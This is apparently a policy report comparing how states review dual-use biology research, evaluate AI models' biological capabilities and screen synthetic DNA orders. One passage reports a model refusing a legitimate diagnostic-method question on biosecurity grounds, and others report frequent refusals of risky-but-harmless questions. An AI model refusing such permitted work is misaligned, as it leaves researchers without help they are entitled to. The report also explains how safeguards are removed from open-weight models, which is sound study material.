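| Test whether live Rift Valley fever virus could escape a vaccine | Review, possible refusal | Permit needed |
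| Design new viral proteins on a computer and make none of them | No review | No permit needed |

In the original project, the protein cannot infect anyone and none of A's listed outcomes is likely. The laboratory in D still needs a permit because the gene comes from a listed virus. Waiting for the permit adds little safety, although D's authorities do learn what the laboratory is handling.

The results are reversed for the unlisted livestock virus. A would look closely at the experiment, but the laboratory in D could accept it from any customer. If a private company with no public funding ordered the same work, nobody would review it, because A's rule applies only to institutions that it funds. D could fix this by requiring the laboratory to review risky experiments regardless of the organism.

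With the live virus, both states assess the same hazards. Some repetition is useful, because A's committee knows the purpose of the work and D's authorities can inspect the building. But the group may have to write two risk assessments in different formats, and one state may refuse what the other allows. A shared set of documents would reduce the paperwork without requiring either state to accept the other's decision.

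If A were the United States, location could decide the matter before anyone considered the science. If D were a country of concern, federal money could not pay for even the harmless original experiment. If it were not, using a foreign cloud laboratory might well count as a foreign component, and NIH would expect a lead scientist there. A cloud laboratory that only carries out instructions may have nobody suited to the role.

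State B, which hosts the AI model, raises a similar problem. The July policy prohibits purely computational research only if a listed country, institution or individual is involved. It does not specify whether sending questions to a model hosted in a listed country counts as involvement.

### What the international standards ask for

Three international documents give partners common guidance, but none specifies which experiments are too dangerous. WHO's 2022 framework is the broadest, covering biosafety, laboratory security and dual-use research. It recommends that governments assess their risks and give named authorities responsibility and resources. It also sets out tasks for scientists, institutions, funders and publishers. States choose their own definitions and penalties, so two countries could follow the framework and still disagree about every row of the table above.

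The *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021) are shorter and address scientists and their institutions. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, developed them from an earlier proposal by China and Pakistan. Their ten principles include obeying the law, considering misuse throughout a project, training staff and taking care with publication. The guidelines are voluntary and contain no procedure for deciding disputed cases. Their main value for coordination may be that Chinese and American institutions wrote them together when the two governments agreed on little in this area.

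ISO 35001, published in 2019, is a management standard for laboratories that handle hazardous biological materials. To meet it, a laboratory has to identify its hazards, assess and control the risks, train staff, investigate failures and audit itself. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. The standard leaves the laboratory and national law to set the acceptable level of risk. If the cloud laboratory in D held a certificate, A's funder would have some evidence that the laboratory was well run, but would still have to decide whether the experiment was a good idea.

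WHO's framework outlines a system for a state to set up, the Tianjin guidelines describe how its scientists should behave, and ISO 35001 helps a laboratory carry out what a reviewer requires. A country with no dual-use rules could adopt all three fairly quickly. It would still have to define what triggers a review, and the most experienced countries disagree about how to do that.

### Lists or outcomes

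Control lists cover only known organisms, which is as much a weakness in research review as in DNA screening. Berman points out that AI tools can now design sequences that may be dangerous but appear on no control list. Researchers may propose to design new viral proteins without naming any listed agent, because the proteins do not exist yet.

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, the virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that dual-use policies reflect risks from new technologies, including AI. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they also want policies to acknowledge the wider benefits of genetically modifying viruses.

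The July policy covers proposals to make a dangerous agent that was designed on a computer, but it generally does not cover the design work itself. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. There is a reasonable case for delaying review until someone plans to make the agent, since a file cannot infect anyone and reviewing every computer model would overwhelm committees. But the file can be sent abroad instantly, and the country where someone makes the agent may have no outcome-based rule.

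Critics of outcome-based rules object that scientists cannot tell in advance what is allowed. The official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls the new policy "a single, clear standard". But Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the possible ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism carries particular weight because he has long favored stricter controls.

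The policy's wording supports him. A research group that adapts a virus to mice to test a drug changes the range of hosts the virus infects. Whether the policy prohibits that work depends on the chance of serious harm to society. It counts an outcome as possible if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but gives no number. Two competent committees could easily reach different answers, even within one country.

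Vague rules can also slow useful work. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' concern that restricting carefully regulated research could leave countries less prepared for outbreaks. A cautious university may send every borderline project for review, or drop it, rather than risk its federal funding. Current delays are weaker evidence against outcome-based review, because many come from missing guidance and would also have occurred under a new list.

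Outcome rules can also miss things, because the seven outcomes are themselves a list. The poliovirus synthesis of 2002 might not fit any of them today, because Wimmer's group made type 1 poliovirus, which still circulates in the wild, and did not set out to make it more dangerous. Re-creating type 2, which WHO has declared eradicated, would probably qualify. The 2002 experiment troubled people mainly because it demonstrated a method, and neither approach covers methods well.

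States would probably do best to agree on a short list of agents that always trigger review and to apply an outcome test to everything else. A short list is easy to compare and translate. States would also need to publish anonymized decisions so that a committee in one country could see how others had judged similar work. The American third-party body must report publicly each year on its recommendations, and those reports could become a first set of precedents if they contain enough detail.

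## Evaluating the biological capabilities of AI models by common methods

An evaluation of the AI model that the researchers use should establish how much more the model could help someone cause harm than the tools they already have, an effect known as uplift. It should also establish whether the model's safeguards work. Developers train models to refuse some requests and add filters, often called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers.

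Measuring uplift requires a version of the model with its safeguards off, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that does not know the answer. Testing the safeguards requires the version that the public will use. An institute that can only log in as an ordinary customer can therefore test the safeguards, but it will probably underestimate what the model can do.

### Question sets and planning tasks

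The cheapest method is to give the model questions with known answers. One widely used test, the Virology Capabilities Test from the US nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on the portions of the test they took, novices with access to language models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices may have used older models, which could explain part of the gap between their scores and the models', but the gap also suggests that novices often fail to get the best answer out of a model or to recognize it.

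Any institute can repeat a question set quickly, and the score measures whether a model has the relevant knowledge, but not whether a person could act on its answers. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that fails the questions is unlikely to teach a user much.

In a planning task, a person with access to a model writes a plan for a whole project, and graders compare it with a list of what a workable plan must contain. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a task in which 20 novices planned the reconstruction of a virus, graded against a list of 14 elements. Ten used Beam, the company's new model, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but warned that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier.

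That conclusion is stronger than the trial's design supports. Both groups had an AI model, so the trial can compare Beam with Kimi K3 but cannot measure how much either adds to an ordinary internet search. Reflection acknowledges that nobody carried out the plans in a laboratory.

Planning tasks also need expert graders, who are expensive and hard to find. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried grading with software instead, but concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. Two countries that use different automated graders may therefore get different scores for the same plan.

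### Agent tasks

An AI agent is a model that can use software and carry out a series of steps by itself. Evaluators test an agent by giving it a task and checking the result. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested whether seven models could choose and run biological design tools. An agent that could do this might let people without specialist training use the tools.

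The models were good at naming a tool for a stated function, with many scoring around 80%, but all of them did worse when the question described a realistic project. Agents that had to operate two of the tools completed many of the steps, but most could not do so consistently. Their failures often came from mishandling data or working without supervision. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help.

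Most agent tasks take place entirely on a computer, so checking some of them in a laboratory is useful. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of such tasks, includes one laboratory check, in which a model wrote the program for a robot that joins pieces of DNA. All three runs worked, a better result than in simulation. The researchers suggest this was because they kept showing the model its error messages until the program ran, whereas in simulation it did not always check its own work. Three runs are very few, but they show that a computer-based score can be too low as well as too high.

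### A controlled trial in the laboratory

The most realistic public evidence comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off.

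Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and had no instructor. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

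Other results were more favorable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and on average they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range. The range extends from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, and a value of 1, meaning no effect, is well inside it. The researchers put the probability of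 some positive effect at about 86%, which is suggestive, but they devised this analysis after the trial.

The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. But the results make a very large effect unlikely for those models and users.

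The trial's implications for a real attempt at misuse are less clear. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

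### Wrong advice or lack of skill

One explanation for the weak result was that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire at the bench and that is hard to convey in writing. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND tested this explanation against the participants' chats and notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, concentrated on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection before any laboratory work. This choice requires computer analysis but no manual skill.

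In the AI group, 60 people requested materials. The original study counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly because their requests included the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

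About 21% of those who chose correctly completed the task on the original count (12 of 56), compared with 41% on the new count (12 of 29). The higher figure makes lack of manual skill look like a smaller obstacle, but Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper estimate. The 29 may also have been more careful than the others, and so more likely to succeed in the lab. The recount covers only the AI group, so it does not change the comparison between the two groups.

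The cause matters for policy because bad advice is easier to fix than a lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial might find more uplift. This is plausible, but better advice on a computer task does not prove that more novices would succeed in the laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Until such a trial has results, governments should not treat the 2025 result as reassurance about current models.

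### Biological design tools

Measuring how much a tool helps novices is the wrong test for most biological design tools, because their users are usually trained scientists. For example, a team from Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, used Evo 2 to design the genomes of 16 working bacteriophages. The journal *Science* published the study in August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

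No question set would have revealed this ability. The researchers had to make the DNA and see whether the viruses grew. But the study provides little evidence about whether the same method would work for viruses that infect people, and the team had expertise and equipment that few others have.

Building the phages was a convincing test, and it was safe. The equivalent test with a dangerous human virus would create the hazard that the evaluation is meant to prevent. Evaluators therefore have to use harmless substitutes or computer predictions and argue that the results carry over to dangerous viruses. Countries could usefully agree on a set of substitutes and on what to measure: the share of designs that work, how far they differ from anything known, and how much expert labor the tool saves compared with older methods.

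Safeguards are also different for tools that cannot hold a conversation, because users cannot ask them dangerous questions that they could refuse. Developers can instead withhold some training data, and Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. An evaluation would then have to test whether the tool is still poor at designing such viruses, including after someone has trained it further.

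Lee and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,100 tools released worldwide since 2019. No country is likely to test them all, so it would make sense for institutes to divide the testing of the most capable ones among themselves.

### Why results do not transfer between countries

In the vaccine project, state B hosts the AI model and state A funds the research group. Suppose institutes in both countries evaluate the model and make different choices.

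| Choice | Institute in A | Institute in B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions with fixed answers | A full plan, graded by experts |
| Prompting effort | One attempt | Ten attempts, and the best one counts |
| Tools allowed | None | Web search and design software |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
| Comparison | Internet search | An older AI model |
| Threshold for concern | Helps novices with known pathogens | Helps experts with new ones |

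Institutes A and B could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake. Prompting effort alone can have a large effect. If the model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, A, which allows one attempt, will record a success 30% of the time. B, which allows ten and counts any success, will record one about 97% of the time, because the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

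Safeguards can also make a capable model look weak. If a model could answer 80% of the questions but refuses half of those, and the institute counts a refusal as a wrong answer, the score falls to 40%. Lee and colleagues encountered this problem because the developers' models or filters often blocked questions that involved some risk.

Evaluations of agents have more sources of variation because the results also depend on the software around the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the setting of the test. Even within one country, an evaluation therefore needs a clear description of its setting.

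Developers also define their thresholds differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's policy of the same year set the comparable level at significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining biological weapons and deploying them. It therefore covers acquisition and use, while OpenAI's definition focuses on creation. Companies revise these definitions, so an institute that reports a model as above or below a threshold should say which version it used.

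Reflection compared Beam with a recent rival, Kimi K3, instead of with the tools of an earlier year. A good argument for this approach is that withholding a model does little to reduce risk if an equally capable one is already available. But the comparison gets easier to pass with every release. If each new model gives 10% more help than the last, and developers regard 10% as acceptable, ten releases will pass while the total help grows 2.6-fold. Evaluators could also report a comparison with a fixed baseline, which would show this growth but reveal little about what one more release would change.

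### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, so that anyone can download and run them. A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair faulty safeguards. It can do none of this for downloaded copies that other people run, and those people can alter the model to remove its refusals.

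Open weights change which state has any control. If the vaccine group downloads a model made in B and runs it on the university's computers in A, the group's questions never reach B. The authorities in B cannot get logs from the developer, because it has none, and a new law in B will not remove the copies in A. The useful time to evaluate an open-weight model is therefore before its release, with its safeguards off. After release, institutes everywhere can test exactly the same model without the developer's permission, which helps coordination.

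ChinaTalk claims that leading Chinese models match Western ones on tests of dual-use biological capability but have considerably weaker safeguards. It also describes China's AI industry as more open-source. If both claims are correct, China's decisions about releasing models affect every other country's safeguards.

The evidence on safeguards is thin, however. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a 2026 post on the blog bede.im, compared six models on a legitimate question about a laboratory method for diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. An expert graded the best answers from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek, above Claude Opus 5's. One harmless question can't show how these models would handle a dangerous one, but it does show a drawback of strict safeguards, which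 may push honest researchers toward models that have fewer, much as slow DNA screening might push them toward another provider.

Lee and colleagues also found frequent refusals by closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Comparisons of open and closed models often mix the effect of openness with that of country of origin, because the strongest open-weight models are largely Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. A fair comparison would include open-weight models and hosted services from both countries.

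It is also unclear how consistently models apply their safeguards. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes tests of about 30 leading models on 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dual-use. There are also refusal tests for biology, such as *BioTIER* (2026). Institutes could run one on both Chinese and Western models and report which dangerous questions each model answers and which harmless ones it refuses.

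### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments already have a body that could organize common tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

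The network held its first joint test in November 2024. Members examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages in the second, which is described in the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). This matters for biology because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and an institute that tests only in English would miss the failure.

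The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents and is the latest the network has announced. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Members divided the work, and the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI names nine participants, every network member except the United States, and says the aim was to improve methods for testing agents.

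The network's members have practiced testing together, but none of the announced subjects was biological, so they have not shown that they would agree about a model's biological capabilities. Members may be reluctant to exchange test questions because some could help someone planning harm.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, written mainly for independent evaluators. It covers choosing a test, setting up the model, scoring, keeping logs and drawing out a model's full ability. If institutes followed it, some of the differences in the table above would shrink, especially those in prompting effort. The institutes would still have to decide what level of capability is too dangerous.

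### What institutes could share

Protocols are the easiest thing to share. A protocol for a biological test could specify the task, the number of attempts, the tools and the state of the safeguards without revealing any of the test's questions. Institutes should also agree on a comparison group. Hong and colleagues compared AI users with people who had only the internet. Future trials could include that same group, even if they add others, so that their results are comparable.

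A common reporting format would let a government judge a foreign test result before relying on it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute and published by the country's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system tested and the uncertainty. It also asks them to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, sorts biological results into those to publish, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private. Companies have a commercial interest in keeping bad results private, so governments should have a say in how results are sorted.

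Two institutes could measure how far their methods differ by running the same open-weight model on the same harmless biology tasks and comparing these reference results. If one scored the model at 40% and the other at 70%, the gap would come from their methods or from chance, and repeated runs would show how much was chance. The institutes could then find the cause before they tested an unreleased model. Running their automated graders on a shared set of plans already graded by experts would show how far the graders differ.

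Sensitive questions require more protection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun a program that could serve as a template. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* explains that outside experts submit test data, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment so that nobody can train on the data. The program's initial subjects include genomics, but it was not designed for dangerous biology. An institute in B could use a similar arrangement to run A's questions on a model and return only the scores. If A did not trust B with the questions, A's staff could travel to B and run the test themselves.

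Access to unreleased models will probably remain unequal. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) notes that the British and American institutes differ from the rest of the network because their countries host leading AI companies. She proposes that the two institutes share some kinds of information with the other members, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. For biology, they could start by sharing a model's score, the test protocol and whether the safeguards were off. Kenya or Japan could then apply its own threshold to a model it had no chance to test before release.

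## What the national screening rules require

Once the vaccine group has chosen its designs, it orders the DNA. The checks the provider must make before producing it depend on where the provider and the customer are, and sometimes on who is paying. The United States has the most detailed rule, which works through research funding and takes full effect only in October 2027. The European Union has a proposal, and Britain has voluntary guidance. China, which has about a third of the world's providers, had no reported mandatory national screening regime as of September 2026.

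### The American policy of November 2026

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026. It was 15 months late by the terms of the executive order that had called for it. The policy replaces a framework from 2024 that relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they screened. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, and NTI describe a chain of four steps:

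1. NIST writes the standards for screening and keeps the list of sequences of concern, along with the algorithm for identifying them. It then verifies "screeners", the services that compare orders with the list.
2. A supplier sends orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) to a verified screener. It also checks who the customer is, reports flagged orders and keeps its records for at least eight years.
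3. The Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Department of Agriculture, publishes a list of "Adherent Suppliers" that meet these requirements.
4. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, buys synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from suppliers on the list.

Separating the screener from the supplier should help small companies. A firm with ten employees can have a verified service screen its orders instead of building software and proving to NIST that it works. Providers, equipment manufacturers and resellers may also meet the requirements jointly, so a reseller could check a customer it knows while the manufacturer has the sequence screened.

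NIST will run adversarial tests on both screeners and suppliers. This is probably the biggest improvement on the 2024 framework, because a supplier can have good screening software and still ignore its warnings.

### Which orders and sequences count

The threshold of 50 nucleotides exempts most primers, short pieces of about 18 to 30 nucleotides that laboratories buy in huge numbers to copy and read DNA. Earlier screening often left out the products of companies that make only short fragments, but this threshold covers many of them. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT whom 王 quotes, objects that it leaves shorter pieces unchecked. Lowering it would bring in a very large number of routine orders, so the choice of threshold depends partly on how much work suppliers can handle.

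The 2024 framework instead asked providers to compare each stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order with known sequences, and this length was due to fall to 50 in October 2026. According to the Center for Health Security, a stretch was of concern if its best match belonged to a federally controlled agent or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence. Controlled agents and toxins were those on the select agent list and, for international orders, also those on the export control list, so a sequence could be of concern only when shipped abroad.

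In synthesis screening, as in research review, lists of organisms can miss dangerous sequences. A 2023 Federal Register notice explained that the health department wanted to go beyond these lists because a sequence from an unregulated organism might contribute to disease if someone placed it in a new genetic setting. The notice also called for equal care with DNA and RNA, because laboratories can convert one into the other.

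The 2024 framework was due to adopt this broader approach on October 13, 2026, by covering sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that, eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised before then. Without it, each company would have had to decide for itself which functions were dangerous, and two careful companies could have reached different answers about the same gene.

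NSTM-6 deals with this by making NIST responsible for both the list and the algorithm. Suppliers will no longer each have to make that judgment, but they will depend on NIST to make it well and on time.

### Benchtop machines, reports and penalties

The 2024 framework already covered sales of benchtop synthesizers. NSTM-6 also requires the machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. In most cases, a machine will presumably have to contact the screener before each run. Some laboratories keep their equipment off the internet to protect confidential work, and the policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

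The screener reports flagged orders directly to federal agencies such as the FBI, and the supplier reports concerns that it could not resolve. The screener's report ensures that the authorities learn of an order even if the supplier is reluctant to report a good customer. But many flagged orders are legitimate, so if every match is reported, the FBI could hear about many orders that the supplier would have cleared with one phone call. How serious this problem is will depend on procedures and deadlines that NIST has not yet standardized.

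An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The government can recover three times its losses, and a private person who knows of the fraud can sue on its behalf and receive a share of the money. The Act covers only false claims made knowingly or recklessly, so an honest mistake in the purchasing office should not create liability.

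One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so the policy may also affect work it does not formally cover. Suppose a university has 200 biology laboratories, and 150 of them have federal grants. It could keep two purchasing systems and trust every laboratory to use the right one, or it could require all 200 to buy from approved suppliers. The second option is simpler and much safer for the university, even though the policy does not appear to require it for work without federal money.

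### The year before the policy takes full effect

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, with the last due in October 2027. Until then, the relevant parts of the health department's 2023 guidance remain in place, but that guidance is voluntary.

The American rules were already confusing before November. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the Trump administration scrapped the 2024 framework in 2025. ASPR's official page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, stated only that agencies would revise or replace it. Ram was still treating the framework's October 2026 deadline as real a few days before the deadline arrived, and the White House replaced the framework about three weeks after the deadline passed. A foreign supplier trying to follow American rules during this period would have had trouble finding out what they were.

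The new timetable is tight because each step depends on the one before. Screeners cannot apply for verification until NIST has written the standards. Suppliers need a verified screener before they can qualify, and buyers need enough qualified suppliers. If NIST took eight months to write the standards, about three months would be left for the other steps. The government would then have to postpone the purchasing requirement or leave researchers with few suppliers and long delivery times. Given what happened to the guidance for the older framework, some delay seems likely.

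Uncertain funding is another reason to expect delay. NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but told *Science* it was uncertain whether the money would arrive. Verification is also a continuing expense, because NIST will have to update its list and repeat its tests as design tools improve.

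### Whom the policy leaves out

The policy's main gap is that it doesn't cover private buyers. The White House wants agencies to implement the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for this. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to.

The rules apply to new benchtop synthesizers but also leave a gap for those already in use, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that many older machines remain in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them. A manufacturer might be able to update the software on a recent machine, but this would be harder for one that has never been connected to a network. Gronvall also points out that researchers can alter existing DNA in many ways without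 ordering a new sequence. No screening rule covers that work, which is one reason for the checks on research proposals and laboratories.

A future president can change or cancel NSTM-6 without Congress, and the policy calls for a review at least every four years. This flexibility may be useful for the technical standards, which need regular updates, but it makes the rule as a whole less reliable. Suppliers abroad may hesitate to pay for verification if the requirement could disappear after an election, particularly since the previous framework lasted only two and a half years.

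### The bills in Congress

A law could cover private buyers and would be harder to reverse. The leading Senate proposal is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in January 2026, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, cosponsored it. As Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require providers to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a NIST program to test biosecurity tools and order an assessment of how the government divides its biosecurity powers. According to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion article in the *Washington Examiner*, the bill includes audits and adversarial testing.

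The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. It appears to be the bill ChinaTalk attributes to August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan and describes as narrower than the Senate bill. NTI sees strengths in both and wants Congress to combine them. The combined bill it prefers would cover every provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, including for sales to foreign customers. It would also require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years.

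Including foreign customers matters because many countries have no screening rule of their own and depend partly on exporters to screen orders. A law that covered only American buyers would let an American supplier ship unscreened DNA abroad, as long as no export control applied.

Both bills expire if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. NTI is already aiming for the next Congress. Support is broad. Besides the company leaders already mentioned, life scientists and former White House officials signed the open letter of June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter*. But people still disagree about the details. Hopkins lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles, along with regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules meant to control them. The largest suppliers have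 the most expertise to offer the people who write the standards, and they could afford requirements that would drive out smaller rivals.

States could act first, as California's Assembly Bill 1864 would by imposing similar requirements within the state. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, writing on behalf of a synthetic DNA company, supports stronger rules but warns that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. Countries face the same problem with each other, but Congress can solve it within the United States by passing one law.

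### The European proposal

The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025. Most of it aims to help the biotechnology industry grow, but Chapter VIII would make screening orders and customers a legal duty. The duty would cover benchtop synthesizers as well as DNA made to order. It would not depend on public funding, so a German start-up's order would fall under the same rule as a university's.

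The proposal is a regulation, so it would apply in all 27 member states without separate national laws. It becomes binding only if both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt it, and they can change the text first. Suppliers therefore know what kind of duty to expect but cannot yet build their systems around its exact wording.

A common regulation would remove most of the incentive to seek out EU countries with weak rules. Some might remain, because EU regulations usually leave inspections and penalties to national authorities. If one country inspected its suppliers every year and another only after complaints, DNA from both could still circulate freely in the single market.

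### Britain and New Zealand

Under Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids should check sequences and customers, and buyers should choose suppliers that do so. There is no penalty for ignoring the guidance. The government could make it binding through legislation, or follow the American approach and make compliance a condition of research grants. Grant conditions would be quicker but would leave out private companies, as they do in the United States.

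British law already regulates some customers who buy synthetic DNA. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires laboratories to notify the Home Office before they hold listed pathogens or genetic material associated with those pathogens' ability to cause disease. A laboratory that buys such a gene may therefore have a legal duty to notify the government, while the company that sold it has only guidance to follow. The notification duty helps the authorities keep track of honest laboratories but does little about customers who would ignore it. Suppliers are better placed to notice those customers.

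Hopkins lists New Zealand among the places with screening initiatives comparable to those in the United States. The initiative there is part of the Gene Technology Bill, which the government introduced in December 2024. The bill's main purpose is to replace the country's restrictive rules on genetic modification, so whether any screening requirement is adopted depends on a wider and more contentious debate. New Zealand is a small market that imports much of its synthetic DNA, so a rule for importers and buyers would probably matter more than one for local manufacturers.

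### China and other Asian countries

China has no reported screening mandate, but its Biosecurity Law requires buyers to register important equipment and special biological agents that appear on a government control list, and forbids individuals to buy or hold them. Authorities could extend these rules to benchtop synthesizers or dangerous sequences by adding them to the list. The law does not specify how providers should compare sequences with known pathogens or what they should do about a match. Companies such as BGI and GenScript have accepted the IGSC's protocol for these steps, and other Chinese providers can decide for themselves.

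Unlike most countries, South Korea has a law specifically for synthetic biology, which took effect in April 2026. The law is mainly intended to promote research and industry, and it does not require suppliers to screen orders.

Export controls are the closest thing to a common legal rule in the region. Japan, South Korea and India belong to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their lists of biological and chemical exports. These lists include genetic material from certain pathogens, and exporters need a licence to send it abroad. Singapore and China have their own export lists. The controls are binding and apply to private buyers, but they usually don't cover domestic sales. A supplier can comply only if it recognizes that a sequence is on the list, so the controls give many suppliers a legal reason to screen foreign orders, even in countries without a screening law.

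### The rules compared

| | United States: NSTM-6 | EU: proposed Biotech Act | UK: guidance of 2024 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Condition of federal funding, in full force from October 2027 | Proposal; would apply directly in every member state | Voluntary | No screening mandate reported by September 2026 |
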